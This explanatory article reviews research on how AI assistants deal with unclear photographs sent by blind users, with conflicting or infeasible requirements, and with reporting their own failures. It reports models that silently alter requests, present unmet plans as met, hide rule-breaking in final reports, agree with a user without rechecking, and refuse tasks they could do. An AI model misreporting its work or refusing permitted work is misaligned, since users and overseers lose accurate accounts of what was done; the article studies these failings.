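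Some participants caught mistakes because the answer was implausible. When Be My AI read the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. Another user questioned a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and suggested $69.99, and the app changed its answer. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that the app may have agreed without checking the picture again. A few participants accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had little way to check.

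Participants also wanted different amounts of detail. One, who had lost their sight later in life, wanted to know the exact shade of clothes because "there must be dozens of shades of blue". Another, blind from birth, preferred broad categories such as black or red. An assistant could learn a user's preferences by asking once and remembering the answer, but Be My AI had no lasting memory of them.

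### How often a second photograph helps

VizWiz, an older collection of blind people's photographs and questions, gives some idea of how common the problem was before conversational assistants. In a random sample of 495 of its questions, each with a single reply, 7% were unanswerable. In the daily-life part of "Say It My Way", 5.5% stayed unanswerable, and another 10.4% became answerable only after the user sent more photographs.

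The difference between 7% and 5.5% is small enough to be chance, but the effect of retaking photographs is more informative. The original photographs fell short in about 16% of the interactions, and new ones solved about two-thirds of those cases. The true share of poor photographs could differ, because participants chose which interactions to submit and were rarely in a hurry. Still, a reply that leads to another photograph is more useful than one that ends the conversation.

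### A step the user can take

Missing-image tests check only whether the model admits the problem. "I can't see what you're showing me" would pass OpenAI's chart test, but the Model Spec lists that very reply as a violation in the glare example. A useful flag also gives the user a step they are able to take, and that depends on the user:

| Reply about the pill bottle | Can a sighted user act on it? | Can a blind user act on it alone? |
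|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer that." | No | No |
| "I can't read the label. What is the medication called?" | Yes | Only if they already know |
| "The photo is unclear. Please take a better one." | Yes | Perhaps, but it doesn't explain how |
| "I can see only the end of the name. Turn the bottle a little to the right and take another photo." | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI recommends something close to the second reply. It suits someone who can read the bottle, but a blind user may have sent the photograph because they can't. The same goes for reading a page aloud. The chance of a usable answer in the value-of-a-question formula is then close to zero.

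The last reply can also fail, as it did for the participant with the bottles. After two or three attempts, the assistant should stop asking for photographs and suggest that the user phone the pharmacy or ask a sighted person.

An assistant often won't know whether the user can see. In "Say It My Way", one participant told Be My AI that they were blind and asked what was around an object instead of where it was in the frame. Be My AI then described the surroundings more fully. But users shouldn't have to disclose a disability to get a suggestion they can use. If a photograph of a medication bottle doesn't show the name, the assistant can ask for the name and, in the same message, explain how to turn the bottle for another photograph.

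## Exact or conflicting constraints the assistant cannot satisfy

Some requests are clear and complete, but the assistant still can't do everything they ask. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants an assistant that can't follow an instruction to say so and then try to follow the others. It should refuse the whole request only if there is no way to proceed. For example, if a user wants a short biography with a portrait and the assistant can't make pictures, it should write the biography and mention that the portrait is missing.

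One of OpenAI's examples is a poem in which each line must have an exact number of syllables. A patient poet could write it, but a language model writes in tokens, which don't line up with syllables, so it can miscount without detecting the error. That makes the rule harder to apply here than with the portrait. An honest reply would include the poem and mention that some lines may have the wrong number of syllables.

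Some requests would defeat the poet too, because their requirements contradict each other.

### A trip that doesn't fit the budget

Suppose a user wants to spend three nights in the centre of a city, with breakfast and free cancellation, for at most $300. The cheapest central hotel charges $120 a night, so three nights cost $360. The user would have to spend more, stay fewer nights or choose a hotel outside the centre.

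These three requirements form a smallest conflicting set, which is a group of requirements that can't all be met but could be if the user dropped any one of them. Breakfast doesn't belong to the set if the hotel includes it in the price, because giving it up would save nothing. ("Smallest" means only that every member is needed for the conflict. Another conflict in the same request might involve fewer requirements.)

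Optimisation solvers, programs that search for the best solution within given limits, can find such a set automatically. The solver first needs the requirements as formulas. If n is the number of nights and p the price per night, the conflict is between n = 3, p ≥ 120 and n × p ≤ 300. A simple method then removes one requirement at a time and checks whether the rest can be met:

| Requirement removed | Can the rest be met? | What the solver does |
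|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | No | Leaves it out |
| Free cancellation | No | Leaves it out |
| Three nights | Yes, with two nights for $240 | Puts it back |
| Central location | Yes, at a $90 hotel outside the centre | Puts it back |
| $300 limit | Yes, for $360 | Puts it back |

After one pass, only the three conflicting requirements remain. If the request contains a separate conflict, the solver has to run again after the user resolves the first.

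A user who knows which constraints conflict can see which changes would help. If the assistant replied only "I couldn't find anything suitable", the user might give up breakfast, which wouldn't resolve the conflict. The assistant could instead write, "Three nights in the centre cost at least $360. Would you rather spend $60 more, stay two nights or look outside the centre?"

The solver's answer depends on the formulas and facts it receives. If the user wrote "around $300" and the assistant turned that into a strict limit, the solver would rule out a hotel at $310. The $120 also depends on which hotels the assistant found, so the assistant should say where it looked. Some wishes, such as "a hotel with some character", have no obvious formula.

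### Four ways to handle a conflict

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, studied how agents behave on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's tablet use. They ran 18 models three times on each task, with a simulated user who could answer questions and ask for revisions. Where a request's requirements could not all be met, a judge model sorted the agent's behaviour into four types. In the trip example, they would look like this:

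| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| States infeasibility only | "Three nights in the centre won't fit your budget." |
| States it and offers an alternative | "That would cost $360, but two nights would cost $240." |
| Silently changes the request | Plans two nights without mentioning the third |
| Pretends the request was met | Presents a three-night plan as costing $300, although the hotel charges $360 |

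The second is usually the most useful. The last two are worse than a refusal, because the user may not discover the problem until they try to pay or have no room on the third night.

On average, across the 14 models for which detailed figures are available, agents explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of the cases with a conflict. The individual rates varied widely:

| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative |
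|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% |

(The individual rates come from a comparison with the models' descriptions of themselves. Every model always claimed this behaviour, so its similarity score equals the share of cases in which it actually behaved that way.)

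The remaining cases fall under the other three types. Song and colleagues report that Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. Differences of a few points mean little, partly because the labels involve judgement. Three people labelled a sample of runs on all the behaviours in the study, and all three agreed on only 47% of the labels. But this disagreement can hardly explain the gap between 75% and 9%.

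The models' descriptions of their own behaviour are not much help to someone choosing between them. When each of the 14 models was asked ten times how it typically handles requirements that can't all be satisfied, the answer was "explains the incompatibility and offers alternatives" all 140 times. The models can evidently identify the desirable answer, but that doesn't mean they behave that way.

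Hidden failures also occur when agents work alone. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Agents that broke the rule often did not disclose this in their final reports.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

An assistant may fail to mention a conflict because it never noticed it. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether assistants notice conflicts and whether they tell the user about them. The researchers wrote 100 detailed requests for emails, stories, plans and other texts, then added requirements that contradicted the existing ones. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. It had to begin with both "I hope this message finds you well" and an apology.

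In the first test, models only had to say whether a request contained a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on F1 and GPT-4o scored 84.9%, while random guessing would score about 49%. F1 combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real.

In the second test, the models simply received the requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any conflict 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best but alerted the user in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked what the user wanted, and in 9% it chose a solution itself and said so. The models that Su and Cardie tested on ambiguous questions had a similar gap between recognising a problem and asking about it.

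Some models acknowledged conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of responses to requests with one or two conflicts, and in 64% of responses to requests with five or six. Acknowledgement would help users more when there are few conflicts, because they are more likely to overlook a single contradiction in a long request than six.

When models in ConInstruct didn't mention a contradiction, they tended to follow whichever requirement came later. That resembles OpenAI's rule that an instruction in a later message replaces an earlier one, which makes sense when someone asks for three nights and then writes "actually, make it two". But the contradictions in ConInstruct are within a single message, where sentence order is weak evidence of which requirement the user cares about more.

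These models are old, and the newer ones in Song and colleagues' study seem to do better, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 70% far above GPT-4o's result. But the tasks also differ. An agent planning a trip can discover that the budget is too small and offer an obvious compromise, while there is no sensible compromise for an email that must have both five and ten sentences.

### Many exact requirements at once

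A model can fail to meet a long list of requirements even when none of them conflict. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 requirements that a program could check. For example, an essay on renewable energy might need exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e".

The failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement falls quickly as requirements are added. A model that gets each line of a 12-line poem right 90% of the time will get the whole poem right only 0.9¹² = 28% of the time. In Vasileva's tests, even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

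Vasileva also examined how models failed when they had to avoid a certain letter. A failure counted as a refusal if the model declared the task infeasible and used the banned letter while explaining why.

| Model | Failures | Refusals among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 (90%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 (92%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 (86%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 (27%) |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 (19%) |
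| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 |

A user who gets a refusal knows that they haven't got what they asked for, but the refusal can still be wrong. GPT-5.2's refusals are therefore not enough to conclude that it is honest about its limits and that Claude 4.6 Opus hides its failures. Across all kinds of requirements, GPT-5.2 refused about half of the solvable prompts that it failed, saying that the task couldn't be done when it could truthfully have said only that it hadn't managed it. If some of the banned-letter prompts were among those that Vasileva had deliberately made impossible, GPT-5.2 was right to refuse those.

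Claude 4.6 Opus nearly always attempted the text, and in 156 of its failures the banned letter slipped into the content. The count doesn't show whether the model warned the user of a possible mistake, so readers can't tell honest attempts from false claims of success. It also covers only failures. A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Many users would be happy to correct one stray letter themselves.

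Another 32 of Claude 4.6 Opus's failures came from remarks that restated the rule and so contained the banned letter. For example, an essay might avoid "j" and then end with a note that it contains no "j". Other models did this too, and an audit of an earlier version of the benchmark traced 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's banned-letter failures to such notes. Assistants should keep any comment on the requirements separate from the text, because otherwise a warning about a poster's wording could end up printed on the poster.

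One of the deliberately impossible prompts banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". In such conflicts, models nearly always included the required word and broke the ban. Vasileva reports no "hallucinated compliance" on the impossible prompts, but this means only that no response passed the program's checks, which no text could have done. A response that included "telephone" and claimed to have avoided "e" would have counted as an ordinary failure.

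### Can training make models report their failures?

Training a model to follow a rule doesn't teach it to talk about the rule, and may make it worse at doing so. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, without telling either version about the rule. One version learned by imitating recipes with substitutes, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each banned ingredient it left out.

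| Average result on 100 new dishes | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists without any banned ingredient | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The drop in the second row is less striking than it looks, because the original model had no rule against any of these ingredients. When it said it would avoid one, it wasn't reporting a real rule. The last row suggests a better explanation for the drop. The reward penalised the word "garlic" wherever it appeared, so the model learned not to write it, even when describing other people's cooking. This also kept it from writing "I avoid garlic".

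Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not restore its ability to report them. Agarwal also tried rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes but naming them when it described a chef's recipes. The model ended up including them almost everywhere, and only about 3% of its own ingredient lists avoided them.

A user's stated requirements are easier to report because the assistant can reread them in the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about whether an assistant will admit to going over a $300 budget. It does suggest that a reward for following a rule shouldn't also depend on what the model writes about the rule.

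In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI rewarded a model's honesty about its answer separately from the answer itself. After the model answers as usual, OpenAI asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it is unsure about. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If an assistant plans a $360 trip on a $300 budget, its reward for the plan is therefore the same whether or not it admits going over budget.

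OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so if the model had broken instructions in 20% of them, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

This is still the most promising evidence that developers can train models to report unmet instructions. But a confession doesn't correct the answer, and it helps users only if the product shows it to them or turns it into a short warning. It also can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. For example, a model that miscounts the syllables in line 7 may report that every line is correct.

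Imitating a more open model seems to be less effective. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on 258 examples of Claude Opus 5 at work. It then handled conflicts somewhat more like Claude Opus 5, but the change was not statistically significant. The training covered everything Claude Opus 5 did, so examples chosen for how they handle conflicts might work better.

### Too many warnings

A prompt can make models mention conflicts much more often, but at a price. He and colleagues told four models to look for conflicts and ask the user about any they found:

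| Model | Mentioned a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Saw a conflict where there was none, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

Half of these requests contained a conflict. Conflicts would be rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, as with Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. If one request in 20 contained a conflict, GPT-4o with this prompt would correctly stop 48 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly stop 380, so almost nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

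The prompt made the model stop work after each warning until the user replied, so even a false warning delayed the task. A model that isn't sure there is a conflict could instead finish the task and add a sentence below it about the possible conflict. A false warning would then take the user only a few seconds to read. Stopping makes more sense when the conflict is certain or the next step is hard to undo, such as paying for the hotel.

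Even a short note loses its value if the assistant adds it every time. "Some lines may have the wrong number of syllables" is true of almost any poem the assistant writes to a strict count, and the user would still have to check every line. "Line 7 has one syllable too many" is much more useful, but the assistant has to count the syllables first.

### Checking before replying

A program can easily check many exact requirements, even if they are difficult for a language model to follow. A few lines of code can count words, search for a banned letter or add up the cost of a trip. An assistant that can run code could check its draft, correct it, check it again and mention only the problems that remain, which would make its warnings fewer and more precise.

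Agents often give a first result without visibly checking it. Across the 14 models in Song and colleagues' detailed figures, this was true of about 60% of the first results that could have been checked.

Vasileva tested two ways of using extra attempts. In the first, a model reread and revised its own text without help from a program. This raised the share of prompts whose requirements were all met by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but Claude 4.7 Opus didn't improve. In the second, three other models each wrote five versions, and a prompt counted as solved if the checking program accepted any of them. The success rate rose by up to 22 to 24 points.

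If a model succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts should succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. With five attempts, the models succeeded less than half that often, and they tended to make the same mistake in each version. An assistant should therefore stop after a few attempts and tell the user what is still wrong.

Checking programs make mistakes too. An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's checks found that about 10% of the failures they reported were wrong. Some programs read the asterisks around a bold letter as the first character of a sentence, and others counted "1." in a numbered list as a sentence. An assistant that trusted such a program would waste time correcting good text or warn the user about a problem that didn't exist.

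A program can also accept a result that the user wouldn't. When a prompt required a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the responses that passed contained empty blocks. Similarly, an assistant could meet a 300-word target by padding the last paragraph.

For the poem, a program could look up each word's syllable count in a pronouncing dictionary, though "fire" has one syllable for some speakers and two for others. If line 7 depends on that word, the assistant can tell the user and offer an alternative line without it.
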